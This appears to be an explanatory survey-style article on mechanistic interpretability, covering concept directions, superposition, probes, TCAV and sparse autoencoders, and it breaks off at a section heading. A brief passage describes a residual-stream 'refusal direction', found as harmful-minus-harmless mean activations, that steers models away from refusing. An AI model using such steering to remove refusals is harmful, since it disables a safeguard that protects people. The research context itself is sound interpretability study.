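# Explaining and steering neural networks through concepts in their activations

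## Activations, directions and concepts

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions. Training sets the weights, which are the numbers the network multiplies by, and they then stay the same for every input. For each new input, every layer computes new numbers and passes them to the next layer. An *activation* is the list of these numbers at one layer for one piece of the input, such as a word or a patch of an image.

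Researchers can often write an activation, approximately, as a sum of directions. Many of these directions correspond to a *concept*, meaning something a person can name, such as a topic, a language or a tone. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the word more broadly, for any unit of information that a network reuses, including units nobody has a word for. Some researchers read the directions to explain why a model gave a particular output. Others strengthen or weaken them while the model is running to change its output, which is called *steering*. Both kinds of work belong to mechanistic interpretability, the study of neural networks through their internal computations.

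### One sentence through a transformer

Most of this research concerns transformers, the type of network behind ChatGPT and Claude. Given the unfinished sentence "The Eiffel Tower is in", a transformer first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose each word here is one token. The model then looks up a stored vector, or list of numbers, for each token. In a large model, each vector has thousands of entries. At this point the vector for "in" contains no information about towers or France.

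The five vectors now pass through the layers, each of which has two parts. Attention moves information between positions, so the vector at "in" can pick up something from "Eiffel" and "Tower". The other part, the multi-layer perceptron or MLP, works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix. In the original transformer this function was ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The numbers between the two multiplications are the MLP's neurons. MLPs often retrieve facts, according to Barez and colleagues, so one of them would probably supply the link from the tower to Paris.

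Neither part overwrites the vector it receives. Each adds its output to it, and this running total is the *residual stream*, which every layer reads from and adds to. Leaving aside a rescaling step, the residual stream after layer ℓ is

h_ℓ = h₀ + (attention₁ + MLP₁) + (attention₂ + MLP₂) + … + (attention_ℓ + MLP_ℓ)

where h₀ is the vector that the model looked up at the start. Because the stream is a sum, researchers can split it into contributions. They can also add a contribution of their own halfway through, and the later layers will process it along with everything else.

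After the last layer, the model compares the vector at the final position with a stored vector for every token in its vocabulary. Each comparison gives that token a score, and a higher score means the token has a higher probability of coming next. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) writes this as Pr(y | x) ∝ exp(λ(x) · γ(y)), where λ(x) is the final vector for the text x and γ(y) is the stored vector for the token y. The model picks a token using these probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats the process.

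### Reading a direction

The dot in that formula is the dot product, the main operation in this field. It multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. Geometrically, a vector is an arrow in a space with one axis per entry (*activation space*), and a direction is where an arrow points, whatever its length. If v has length 1, the dot product h · v measures how far the activation h extends along v.

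Suppose activations had only three entries and the direction for "this text is in French" were v = (0.6, 0.8, 0). For the activation (3, 1, 2), the reading is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 + 0 × 2 = 2.6. For (−1, 0.5, 2), it is −0.2, so only the first text looks French. Adding 2v to the first activation raises its reading from 2.6 to 4.6 without changing its components at right angles to v. The same vector can therefore be used both to measure an activation and to change it, which explains much of the appeal of directions.

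### The linear representation hypothesis

The *linear representation hypothesis* is the conjecture that a network stores concepts as directions in its activations. According to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), its two core claims are that a combination of concepts corresponds to the sum of their vectors and that the intensity of a concept corresponds to the length of its vector. An activation vector h can then be written as h ≈ α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + …, where the directions v are fixed and the strengths α vary with the input.

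The idea predates transformers. In 2013, Mikolov and colleagues studied older models that gave each word a single fixed vector, and found that "king" minus "man" plus "woman" was close to "queen", as though the difference between "man" and "woman" represented gender. The vector for a word with several meanings can be a sum of parts that correspond to those meanings. In an example from *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026), the largest parts of the vector for "tie" lie near words for clothing and words for competition records.

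*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) argues that there is reason to expect networks to store concepts along directions, because most of their arithmetic is linear. A neuron can pick up a concept stored this way in a single step, whereas a more complicated format would take several layers to decode. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) attributes linear representations to training. In its simplified mathematical model of text, they result from the next-token objective combined with the kind of solutions that gradient descent, the standard training procedure, tends to find. Experiments on LLaMA-2, a language model from Meta, confirmed some of the theory's predictions.

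The weak version of the linear representation hypothesis holds that networks represent some concepts linearly, and the strong version holds that they represent all concepts this way. The weak version has considerable support, since simple linear readings and steering along single directions both succeed for many concepts. Sharkey and colleagues cite work that refutes the strong version for some models, and certain concepts seem to need several dimensions at once. Barez and colleagues call the hypothesis a useful approximation in some settings, which seems about right.

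### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

Researchers first looked for concepts in individual neurons, each of which is itself a direction (the one along its own axis). They went through image models neuron by neuron and found that some neurons responded to a single concept, such as curves, but many responded to several. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that Dreyer and colleagues found a neuron in ResNet50, an image classifier, that responded strongly to lipstick and to wild boars, and another that responded to clock faces, tall ground-walking birds and combination locks. Neurons like these are called *polysemantic*. Knowing that one is active isn't enough to tell which of its concepts is present. Elhage and colleagues observed that neurons that respond to a single concept seem rare in large language models.

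A neuron may respond to several concepts simply because the concepts don't line up with individual neurons. If two concepts are stored at right angles, one on each of two neurons, rotating the pair by 45 degrees makes both neurons respond to both concepts. The concepts are still as separate as before, and rotating back recovers them perfectly. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to show that polysemantic neurons do not by themselves imply that concepts are crowded together. In the residual stream, there is no reason to expect concepts to align with the axes, because rotating the whole stream and undoing the rotation in the weights that read from it would give the same model. Inside an MLP, the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which makes concepts somewhat more likely to line up with neurons.

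The other explanation is *superposition*, the hypothesis that a network stores more concepts than it has dimensions, in overlapping directions. If it is right, researchers have to search for more directions than the space has dimensions, because no rotation of the axes can find all the concepts. A rotation would be enough if the concepts merely sat at an angle to the neurons.

Elhage and colleagues showed that superposition can happen by building about the smallest network that allows it. The input is a list x of n made-up properties. Each is zero with some fixed probability, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses x into fewer dimensions, h = Wx, and then computes ReLU(Wᵀh + b) as its reconstruction of x. Each column of W is the direction for one property, and the offset b lets the network discard small amounts of noise. Training penalises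 the squared error, weighting important properties more heavily.

With five properties and two dimensions, what the network stored depended on sparsity. When the properties were nearly always present, it stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity it stored four, in two pairs, with the two properties in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Elhage and colleagues saw qualitatively the same change with 20 properties in 5 dimensions and with 80 in 20. A version without the ReLU never stored more properties than it had dimensions, however sparse the data.

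In an example from Shi and colleagues, a single number, h = f₁ − f₂, stores two yes-or-no properties. ReLU(h) recovers f₁ and ReLU(−h) recovers f₂, unless both properties are present, when they cancel and both look absent. If each occurs independently in 5% of inputs, this happens in one input in 400. Without the ReLU, the best linear reading captures only half the variance of either property, no matter how rare they are. So a concept may be present in an activation even though a simple linear reading of it does poorly.

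A space of n dimensions holds only n directions at exact right angles to each other, but the number of *almost* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n. Concepts represented along almost perpendicular directions interfere with each other, because a reading along one direction also picks up a little of every active concept whose direction overlaps with it.

These results show that superposition can occur in a setting built to allow it. Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". Later experiments are somewhat less artificial. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) trained a layer of 1,024 neurons to imitate a layer of 8,192 sparsely active neurons that had learned from ordinary text. The normalised squared error was 0.078, so a narrow layer can evidently approximate a much wider sparse one. The experiment is still artificial because the narrow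 layer was trained specifically to imitate the wide one. Barez and colleagues still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis, partly because Lecomte and colleagues obtained polysemantic neurons in networks that had enough neurons for every property.

The evidence against using neurons as units of analysis is also inconclusive, and some 2026 work disputes how much superposition is needed to explain what researchers find. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) searched Llama-3.1-8B for small groups of neurons that do a recognisable job, such as copying or grammatical agreement. On 10.3% of held-out prompts, groups of at most 128 neurons passed tests of being both necessary and sufficient within at least one layer. Most prompts were not covered, but the share that was is large enough to take seriously.

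### Fixed weights, changed activations

Steering changes a model's activations directly, without needing to change its weights or the input text. At a chosen layer, the operator replaces the activation vector h with h + αv, where α is the steering strength, and the remaining layers compute on the result. The original model is restored when the operator stops adding αv. Fine-tuning instead trains the model further, and the new weights apply to every later input. Prompting changes the text, which affects the activations only through the model's fixed weights. Unlike prompting, steering requires access to the model's internals.

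*From Neural Activations to Concepts* (Lee, Lanza and Wermter, 2023) describes two studies that illustrate the difference between changing activations and changing weights. Bau and colleagues switched off the units tied to trees in an image generator, and its pictures had fewer trees. This changed activations, so the effect lasts only while the units are kept off. Meng and colleagues changed the model itself by rewriting weights in the middle layers of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome.

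### Readable, sufficient, usable for control

Three different claims can be made about concept directions, and evidence for one of them is easily taken for evidence of another.

- A concept is *readable* if some procedure can tell from the activations whether it is present. The usual test is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train on activations with labels and then try on new examples.
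- A set of directions is *sufficient to account for the computation* if it captures what the model uses to produce its output. Researchers test this by replacing activations with versions rebuilt from the directions alone, and by checking whether the account predicts the effect of changes it was not fitted to.
- A direction is *usable for control* if changing it changes the output in the intended way, dependably and without much collateral damage. Only intervention can show this.

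Shi and colleagues define a finer scale with six levels and caution that one level does not necessarily imply the next.

A direction can identify a concept perfectly and still be useless for control. Suppose an activation has two entries, both equal to 1 when the text is French and 0 otherwise, and the later layers compute their preference for a French next word as 4 times the first entry plus 0 times the second. A probe along (0, 1) identifies French without error, but adding 10 along that direction does not change the output. A probe along (1, 0), the direction the later layers do use, would be equally accurate, so accuracy does not distinguish the two. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) makes the general point that many equally accurate probes can pick out different directions, and that one has to intervene to learn which, if any, the model uses.

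A probe's accuracy doesn't always show whether a real network uses the activations being probed. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined image transformers that count objects. In the final layers, a probe could read the count accurately from the patches containing the objects, but those patches no longer affected the answer. In the middle layers, the probe did poorly, but swapping the activations of the same patches could change the prediction.

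Perhaps more often, the model uses only part of the information a probe detects. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) split the direction of a true/false probe on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a Google language model, into features. These features were directions that a separate small network had learned from the model's activations. Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the model's behaviour flipped up to 27% of outputs. Removing the same number of features that mattered only to the probe flipped 6%, compared with 1% for random features. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) likewise found, in two smaller models, that the features that contributed to a probe's score were largely different from those that contributed to the generated text.

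Researchers can also control a model's behaviour without fully understanding the computation behind it. Arditi and colleagues found a single direction in the residual stream that steers language models towards or away from refusing a request. Barez and colleagues point out that this does not show that the direction is the only or complete representation of refusal in those models; equally important structures may remain unidentified.

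## Finding a concept's direction from labelled examples

To find a chosen concept's direction, researchers collect inputs that contain the concept and inputs that don't. They run the model on both groups and record the activations at one layer. Then they either train a classifier to tell the two groups of activations apart or subtract one group's average from the other's.

### Classifiers and averages

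In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced the *concept activation vector* (CAV) for image classifiers. To find the CAV for "striped", they train a linear classifier to separate the network's activations on photos of striped objects from its activations on random photos. This gives a vector v and an offset b such that v · h + b is positive for most activations h from striped photos and negative for most of the others. The CAV is v, which is perpendicular to the flat boundary where v · h + b = 0. The network needs no retraining, and the concept doesn't have to be one of its output classes. For some concepts, 30 photos from an image search engine were enough.

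A linear probe on a language model is the same kind of object. Researchers often use logistic regression, which fits w and b so that 1/(1 + e^−(w · h + b)) is close to 1 for examples with the concept and close to 0 for the rest. The weight vector w serves as the concept direction. Activations usually have more entries than there are examples, so many vectors can separate the training examples perfectly. A penalty on large weights determines which one the regression returns. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) rescales every entry of the activations to the same variance, then fits the probe with such a penalty.

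The *difference of means* needs no training at all:

v = μ⁺ − μ⁻

Here μ⁺ is the average activation over examples with the concept, and μ⁻ is the average over examples without it. Many steering vectors are computed with this formula. For example, the refusal direction of Arditi and colleagues is the average activation on harmful instructions minus the average on harmless ones. Persona vectors apply the same idea to character traits.

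### A worked extraction

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) computed vectors for 500 concepts in Gemma3-27B, which has 62 layers. For "bread", the procedure is:

1. Give the model the prompt "Tell me about bread" in its usual chat format. Record the residual stream at layer 37, at the last token. This is a list of 5,376 numbers.
2. Do the same for 100 unrelated common nouns, and average the results.
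3. Subtract the average from the activation for "bread".

In symbols, v_bread = h_bread − (1/100) Σ h_noun, where the sum runs over the 100 baseline nouns.

The subtraction is needed because h_bread also contains whatever the model represents at the end of any such prompt, for example that a user has asked for information and a reply comes next. The baseline activations contain this too, so subtracting them cancels most of it and leaves the difference between "bread" and an average noun. Because there is only one positive example, the vector may also contain incidental properties of the word, such as how common it is.

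The 500 vectors had an average length of 4,664 ± 982. That is a root-mean-square value of about 64 for each of the 5,376 entries (4,664/√5,376), which is ordinary for this family of models. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, measured how much activations vary among texts with the same label. In the smaller Gemma-3-12B, the variance was 4,000 to 7,000 per entry, a standard deviation of roughly 63 to 84. In LLaMA-3.1-8B, the standard deviation was about 0.1. The length of a concept vector therefore means little unless it is compared with the activations of the same model.

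Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors by dividing their dot product by both lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite vectors. Over all pairs of the 500 concepts, it had a mean of 0.032 and a standard deviation of 0.281. For random directions in this many dimensions, the standard deviation would be about 0.014, so many pairs of concepts must overlap considerably or point partly in opposite directions. After the vectors were scaled to equal length, a single direction explained 18.4% of the variance among them, so they have a good deal in common even after the baseline subtraction.

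### Where classifiers and averages disagree

The vector that best separates two groups of activations often differs from the vector between their means. Suppose an activation has two entries. French text adds 1 to the first entry, and the topic of the text adds the same random amount to both. The difference of means is (1, 0), because the topics average out. A classifier does better with (1, −1), which detects French perfectly because subtracting the second entry from the first cancels the topic. But (1, −1) doesn't describe how French text changes the activation, because French text only changes the first entry.

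The *Fisher discriminant* makes this correction in general:

w ∝ Σ⁻¹(μ⁺ − μ⁻)

The matrix Σ measures how much the entries vary, and vary together, within each group. If activations varied equally in all directions, Σ⁻¹ would only rescale the difference of means, so w would point in the same direction. With fewer examples than dimensions, Σ has no inverse, so Sadeghi and Becker add a multiple of the identity matrix, λI, before inverting. Raising λ gradually moves w from the discriminant towards the difference of means.

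Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, planted concepts in images, for instance by printing a timestamp on some photos of melanomas, and measured how the network's activations changed. They then tested whether the difference of means or the classifier's vector matched that change better. In the image network VGG16, the difference of means matched it better at all 13 convolutional layers on all three datasets, though the classifier's vector was better at separating the examples. The test somewhat favours the difference of means, because the average change is exactly what it estimates. Pahde and colleagues also point out that a classifier's vector depends on the scale of each entry, and that people often skip the rescaling that would help.

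The choice of method makes little difference when the examples are easy to separate. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compared the directions found by logistic regression and the difference of means on a Llama and a Qwen model. For compassion, the cosine similarity between the two directions was 0.99 on Llama and 0.98 on Qwen. For honesty, it was 0.94 on Llama and 0.80 on Qwen, where the honest and dishonest examples were harder to separate.

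For steering, the evidence favours directions near the difference of means. Sadeghi and Becker tried a range of λ values in three language models and compared directions at strengths that disturbed unrelated text equally. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best steering directions lay closer to the difference of means than the best probing directions did. For sentiment, however, an intermediate direction steered 27–56% more strongly than the exact difference of means, though this advantage shrank or disappeared when the same texts were used for probing and steering. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* takes what seems a sensible default approach, using the plain difference of means as its concept direction and a covariance-corrected version only to measure accuracy.

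Work on image models has also returned to using averages. *FastCAV* (Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues, 2025) subtracts the mean of all the examples from the mean of the concept examples. When the two groups are the same size, the result is half the difference of means, so it points in the same direction. This method was on average 46 times faster than training a support vector machine, the usual classifier for CAVs. The speed helps because some layers of recent image models have over a million activations, and researchers often need hundreds of CAVs per concept.

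FastCAV's vectors also varied less than the support vector machine's when Schmalwasser and colleagues swapped in new random images. The average cosine similarity between vectors from repeated runs was 0.60 to 0.83 for FastCAV, depending on the model, and 0.22 to 0.45 for the support vector machine. Some of this consistency comes from reusing the same concept images, which contribute the same mean in every run. The two methods were about equally accurate overall, with some exceptions. In one layer of an image transformer, FastCAV reached 55% accuracy on a concept where the support vector machine reached 95%. Schmalwasser and colleagues think the group means in such cases are too close together relative to the spread of the examples.

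### Confounded examples

None of these methods can distinguish the concept from anything else that differs between the two sets of examples. If the French examples are all news articles and the English ones are all chat messages, the direction will mix language with genre. Testing it on new examples from the same sources won't reveal the problem, because genre predicts the label there too.

Kim and colleagues computed a CAV for "CEO" and used it to sort pictures of stripes. The top three pictures showed pinstripes, probably because the CEOs in the example photos wore suits and ties. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes the same problem for vectors computed from averages. If the labels for one concept correlate with another concept, the vector mixes both.

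The main remedy is to choose better negative examples. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* notes that when the two members of a pair differ only in the concept, subtraction cancels everything they share. Real pairs usually differ in other ways too. If rewriting an honest answer as a dishonest one also makes it longer, the vector will partly encode length. Kim and colleagues suggest *relative CAVs*, which contrast related concepts with each other. To find a direction for stripes, they use dotted and meshed textures as the negative examples, so that the vector does not just separate textures from everything else.

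### Choosing a layer and a position

A concept's direction also depends on the layer it is taken from. Kim and colleagues found that classifiers could recognise colours at every layer of an image network, but recognised objects and people better in the later layers. In ResNet50, Schmalwasser and colleagues ranked textures by how early and how well the network learned them during training. "Wave" ranked first in the first block of layers and 32nd in the last, while "lined" stayed near the top throughout. The choice of layer matters less for some concepts. Sadeghi and Becker used a layer about 44% of the way through each language model, and its average probing score was within 0.004 of the best layer's, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

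In a language model, researchers also have to choose which tokens' activations to use. The last token is a common choice because attention can gather information there from the whole text. Sadeghi and Becker found that using its activations separated the labels better than taking the largest values across all tokens. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) uses nearly the same baseline method as the "bread" example, in Llama 3.1 8B, but averages over every token in the prompt.

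This kind of averaging can dilute the concept. *The SuperActivator Mechanism* (2025) reports that many tokens labelled as containing a concept score no differently from tokens without it, and that a small group of tokens with very high scores provides most of the usable signal. For example, a person may label a whole paragraph as joyful when only a few of its tokens score highly for joy.

### Explaining a prediction with TCAV

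Kim and colleagues wanted CAVs in order to explain predictions, for example to find out whether stripes matter when a network recognises a zebra. Their method, Testing with CAVs or *TCAV*, starts by measuring the sensitivity of one class to one concept on a single image x:

S(x) = ∇h_k(f(x)) · v

Here f(x) is the activation at the chosen layer, h_k is the function by which the rest of the network computes the score for class k from that activation, and v is the CAV, scaled to length 1. The gradient ∇h_k lists how fast the score changes as each entry of the activation increases. S(x) is therefore the rate at which the zebra score rises when the activation moves slightly towards "striped". The TCAV score is the fraction of zebra photos for which S(x) is positive, so it is 0.9 if S(x) is positive for 90 out of 100 photos.

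Any two sets of images produce a concept activation vector (CAV), even if both are random. Kim and colleagues therefore train the CAV many times, typically 500, against different random photos, and keep the concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5. In one layer of GoogLeNet, an image classifier, this test eliminated a spurious link between dots and zebras. The concepts that passed included stripes for zebras and red for fire engines. Others, such as "female" for aprons, suggested bias in the training data.

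They also built a test where they knew roughly what the answer should be. They trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions, some of which were wrong, then removed the captions to measure how much each network relied on the picture. The TCAV scores for cabs and cucumbers closely matched this measure. Fifty people who were shown saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a prediction, identified the more important concept only 52% of the time, barely better than guessing.

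TCAV helped explain why a network that graded diabetic eye disease from 0 to 4 often rated mild cases one level too high. For the mild grade, TCAV gave a high score to a type of aneurysm that doctors associate with more severe disease. The doctor who reviewed the result said she would like the model to give this sign less weight for mild cases.

### What a TCAV score leaves out

The score ignores the size of the effect because it counts only whether each sensitivity is positive. A concept that slightly raises the zebra score on every photo gets 1.0, while one that raises it enormously on 60% of them gets 0.6. As with probes, the model may barely use the direction, a risk that Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues (2022) also raise in *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces*. The significance test doesn't rule this out, because even a tiny effect can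 be perfectly consistent.

An inaccurate direction can reverse the explanation. In the two-entry example above, suppose the score for some class is the first entry plus twice the second, so the gradient is (1, 2). Moving along the true French direction, (1, 0), raises the score by 1. Moving along the classifier's vector, (1, −1), changes it by 1 − 2 = −1. TCAV with the classifier's vector would therefore wrongly indicate that French lowers the class score. Pahde and colleagues construct a similar two-dimensional case.

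*ICON decomposition* (2026) lists further problems from earlier work. Small changes to the concept examples can shift TCAV-type scores substantially, neighbouring layers often give inconsistent answers, and a concept's score is affected by other concepts that often occur with it. For ladybugs in GoogLeNet, Schmalwasser and colleagues found high scores for "polka-dotted", but also for "striped" in the later layers. They suspect that the "striped" score is high because many of the photos contain blades of grass, not because of the ladybugs themselves.

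A high score also doesn't show that a concept accounts for the prediction. Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar (2022), in *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks*, describe a *completeness score* for a whole set of concepts:

completeness = (A_concepts − A_random) / (A_model − A_random)

A_model is the network's normal accuracy, and A_random is the accuracy of guessing. A_concepts is the best accuracy the network can reach when its activation is replaced with one rebuilt from the concept readings alone. A set of concepts that preserves all of the network's accuracy has a completeness of 1, and a set that does no better than guessing has a completeness of 0. A set that includes most of the relevant concepts can still score 0. For example, if a model reports whether an odd number of random bits equal 1, the full set of bits scores 1, but leaving out any single bit reduces the score to 0.

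In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) argue that sensitivity scores don't show whether a concept is necessary or sufficient for a prediction. They erase concepts from the activation and search for the smallest sets whose removal changes the prediction, and for the smallest sets that preserve it when all the other concepts on their list are erased. For some correctly classified images of ships, "harbour" alone was sufficient. They need no labelled images because they compute concept vectors from written captions with CLIP, which represents images and text in the same space, and fit a linear map between CLIP and the network under study.

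This makes it much less work to add a concept, but someone still has to think of it. When completeness is low, Yeh and colleagues suggest labelling more concepts that might be relevant. The score doesn't show which concepts are missing.

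## Splitting activations into many features with sparse dictionaries

Dictionary learning needs no labels, so unlike methods that rely on labelled examples, it can find concepts that nobody thought to label. It takes a large collection of activations from one layer and looks for a list of directions, the *dictionary*, such that a few of them add up to approximately any given activation. People then inspect the directions to see what concept, if any, each one corresponds to. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that dictionaries are most useful when a researcher doesn't know in advance which concept to look for.

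In symbols, a dictionary writes an activation x as

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_M d_M

where b is a fixed offset, each d is a direction of length 1, and each f is the strength of that direction in this activation, which is zero or positive. A direction together with the rule for computing its strength is a *feature*. (Some papers call it a latent.) There are usually many more features than the activation has entries, and nearly all of the strengths are zero for any one activation.

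The idea comes from neuroscience. In 1996, Olshausen and Field tried to explain why many cells in the visual cortex respond to edges at a particular position and angle. They learned a dictionary that could rebuild each small patch of a photograph from a few entries, and the entries resembled short, oriented edges. Coates and Ng in 2011 and Makhzani and Frey in 2014 also found edge-like features in images, using small neural networks called sparse autoencoders. Arora and colleagues applied sparse dictionaries to word vectors in 2018, and Yun and colleagues to the residual stream of a transformer in 2021. *Toy Models of Superposition* then gave researchers a reason to expect that language models store concepts in this form. In autumn 2023, two groups published sparse autoencoders trained on language models. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable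 Features in Language Models*, mainly studied the residual streams of two small models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, in *Towards Monosemanticity*, studied the 512 MLP neurons of a one-layer transformer.

Bricken and colleagues had first tried to train language models whose neurons were sparse enough to interpret directly, but gave up because sparse neurons can still be polysemantic. Suppose a text has exactly one of four equally likely properties, A, B, C or D, each of which determines the next token, and the model has one neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron is on only for A, the model predicts perfectly for A and splits its probability evenly among three tokens otherwise, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3 ≈ 0.82. If it is on for both A and B, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2 ≈ 0.69. Next-token training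 therefore favours the neuron that responds to two properties.

### Encoder, decoder and loss

A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) consists of an encoder, which computes the strengths, and a decoder, which rebuilds the activation from them:

f = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Each row of W_enc works like a linear probe. The encoder subtracts b_dec from the activation, takes the dot product of the result with the row, adds an offset from b_enc, and sets negative values to zero. This gives the feature's strength. The decoder multiplies each strength by the matching column of W_dec, which is the feature's direction d, and adds up the results. Activations in Llama-3.1-8B have 4,096 entries, so a dictionary of 131,072 features for a single layer needs about 1.07 billion weights across the two matrices.

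Training minimises

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + f_M)

averaged over many activations. The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the *L1 penalty*, which makes it costly to use many features, and λ sets how costly. Without a penalty or some other limit, a network this wide could simply copy its input by using all of its features at once. The columns of W_dec also need a fixed length. Otherwise, training could avoid the penalty by making every strength tiny and every column correspondingly long.

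A feature's encoder row and decoder column may point in different directions. Cunningham and colleagues made them identical, which halves the memory needed but sometimes hurt performance on MLP activations. Most later SAEs start with identical rows and columns, then let them diverge during training. This makes sense because the row has to detect a concept while the column has to describe how the concept changes the activation, and the best directions for these tasks often differ, as with classifiers and differences of means. When researchers steer with a feature, they usually add its decoder column.

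The loss depends only on accurate reconstruction and sparsity, so a feature need not match a concept that people can name. Bricken and colleagues leave open whether networks are really composed of features or features are just a convenient description. The loss also doesn't account for how the model uses an activation afterwards. An error that would change the model's output counts the same as an equally large error in a direction that has no effect on later layers. For *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned some of their SAEs with an extra loss term that measures how much the model's predictions change when the reconstructed activation replaces the original.

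### Three directions in a plane

A small example shows what this kind of encoder can and can't recover. Take three directions of length 1 in a plane, 120 degrees apart:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−½, √3/2), d₃ = (−½, −√3/2)

The dot product of any two directions is −½. Suppose the encoder computes ReLU(d · x) for each direction d, with no offsets, and the decoder sums the directions, each multiplied by its ReLU output.

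If the activation is d₁, the dot products are 1, −½ and −½. ReLU sets the negative ones to zero, and the decoder rebuilds d₁ exactly. The same is true of d₂ and d₃, so this two-dimensional space can hold three features without error as long as only one is active at a time.

Now suppose d₁ and d₂ are both active at strength 1. The activation is d₁ + d₂ = (½, √3/2), which also has length 1. The readings for d₁ and d₂ are each 1 − ½ = ½, because the overlap between the two directions cancels half of each. The reading for d₃ is −1, which ReLU sets to zero. The SAE has found the right two features, but it rebuilds the activation at half its length, leaving 25% of the squared length unexplained. Doubling every reading would fix this case, but a feature active alone would then be rebuilt at twice its length.

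No other choice of encoder row and offset solves the problem. The reading for d₁ should be 1 when the activation is d₁, d₁ + d₂ or d₁ + d₃. Those three points don't lie on a line, so if a linear function with an offset equals 1 at all three, it equals 1 everywhere in the plane, including at d₂, where it should be 0. The dictionary can rebuild d₁ + d₂ perfectly with strengths of 1 and 1, but the encoder can't find those strengths in one step.

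Slower methods search for the best strengths separately for each activation. Bricken and colleagues tried several of these and chose the SAE partly because it works on very large datasets. They also worried that a stronger method might recover information that the model can't access. Finding the sparsest combination exactly is NP-hard, meaning no known method does it quickly in every case, so the model is certainly not doing it. But an SAE's encoder is only about as powerful as one of the model's own MLP layers.

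The example exaggerates the problem, because directions in a space with thousands of dimensions can overlap far less than these do. Sparsity also helps, because it makes features less likely to be active together. If each of the three features is active independently in 5% of activations, exactly one is active 19 times as often as exactly two.

### Training a dictionary

To train an SAE, researchers run the language model on a large body of text and record the activations at one layer. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, used between 4 and 16 billion tokens per dictionary. Storing 8 billion activations from one location in Gemma 2 9B took about 100 tebibytes. The whole project, with more than 400 dictionaries in its main release, used over a fifth of the computing power used to train GPT-3. Bricken and colleagues trained on 8 billion activations because features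 seemed sharper and easier to interpret with more data.

Activations from the same document resemble each other, so researchers shuffle them before grouping them into batches. They also divide the activations by a constant, because the typical length of an activation can vary by several orders of magnitude between locations in the network, and without scaling the same λ would have very different effects. Each training step encodes and decodes a batch (4,096 activations in Gemma Scope), computes the loss, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. After training, researchers fold the constant into the SAE's weights so that the SAE works on unscaled activations.

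Some activations never enter the training data. Lieberum and colleagues left out the special tokens that mark the start and end of a text. In *Qwen-Scope* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen team discarded activations of extreme length, which in two of its models occur mostly at the first token. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the team did not specify the exact cut-off. Features may give meaningless readings at positions left out of training, so it seems wise to ignore those readings when looking for the features that are active in a prompt.

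There is no formula for the right number of features, called the dictionary's *width*. Bricken and colleagues tried 512 to 131,072 features for the same 512 neurons and did most of their analysis on a dictionary with 4,096. In a wider dictionary, one general feature often becomes several specific ones, which researchers call feature splitting. Researchers also choose the sparsity level, which they usually report as L0, the average number of features active at one position. They often release several dictionaries with different L0 values. L0 also depends somewhat on the text. Two Gemma Scope dictionaries labelled with L0 values of 36 and 70 averaged 38.3 and 76.1 active features on Wikipedia articles, according to *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*.

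A common problem in training is that some features stop being active on any input. These *dead features* waste capacity, and they can't recover by themselves, because a feature with zero strength contributes nothing to the reconstruction and so receives no correction from the squared error. There are several remedies:

- Bricken and colleagues periodically reset the encoder weights of dead features to match activations that the SAE was rebuilding badly.
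- The Qwen team added a small extra loss term, devised by Gao and colleagues at OpenAI, that trains dead features to rebuild whatever the active ones have missed. Almost all of the dictionaries ended up with a negligible number of dead features.
- He, Shu and colleagues (2024), in *Llama Scope*, allowed 4,096 features to be active at the start, as many as an activation has entries, and reduced the number to its final value over the first 10% of training. They rarely had dead features and needed no extra loss.

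### Why there are several kinds of SAE

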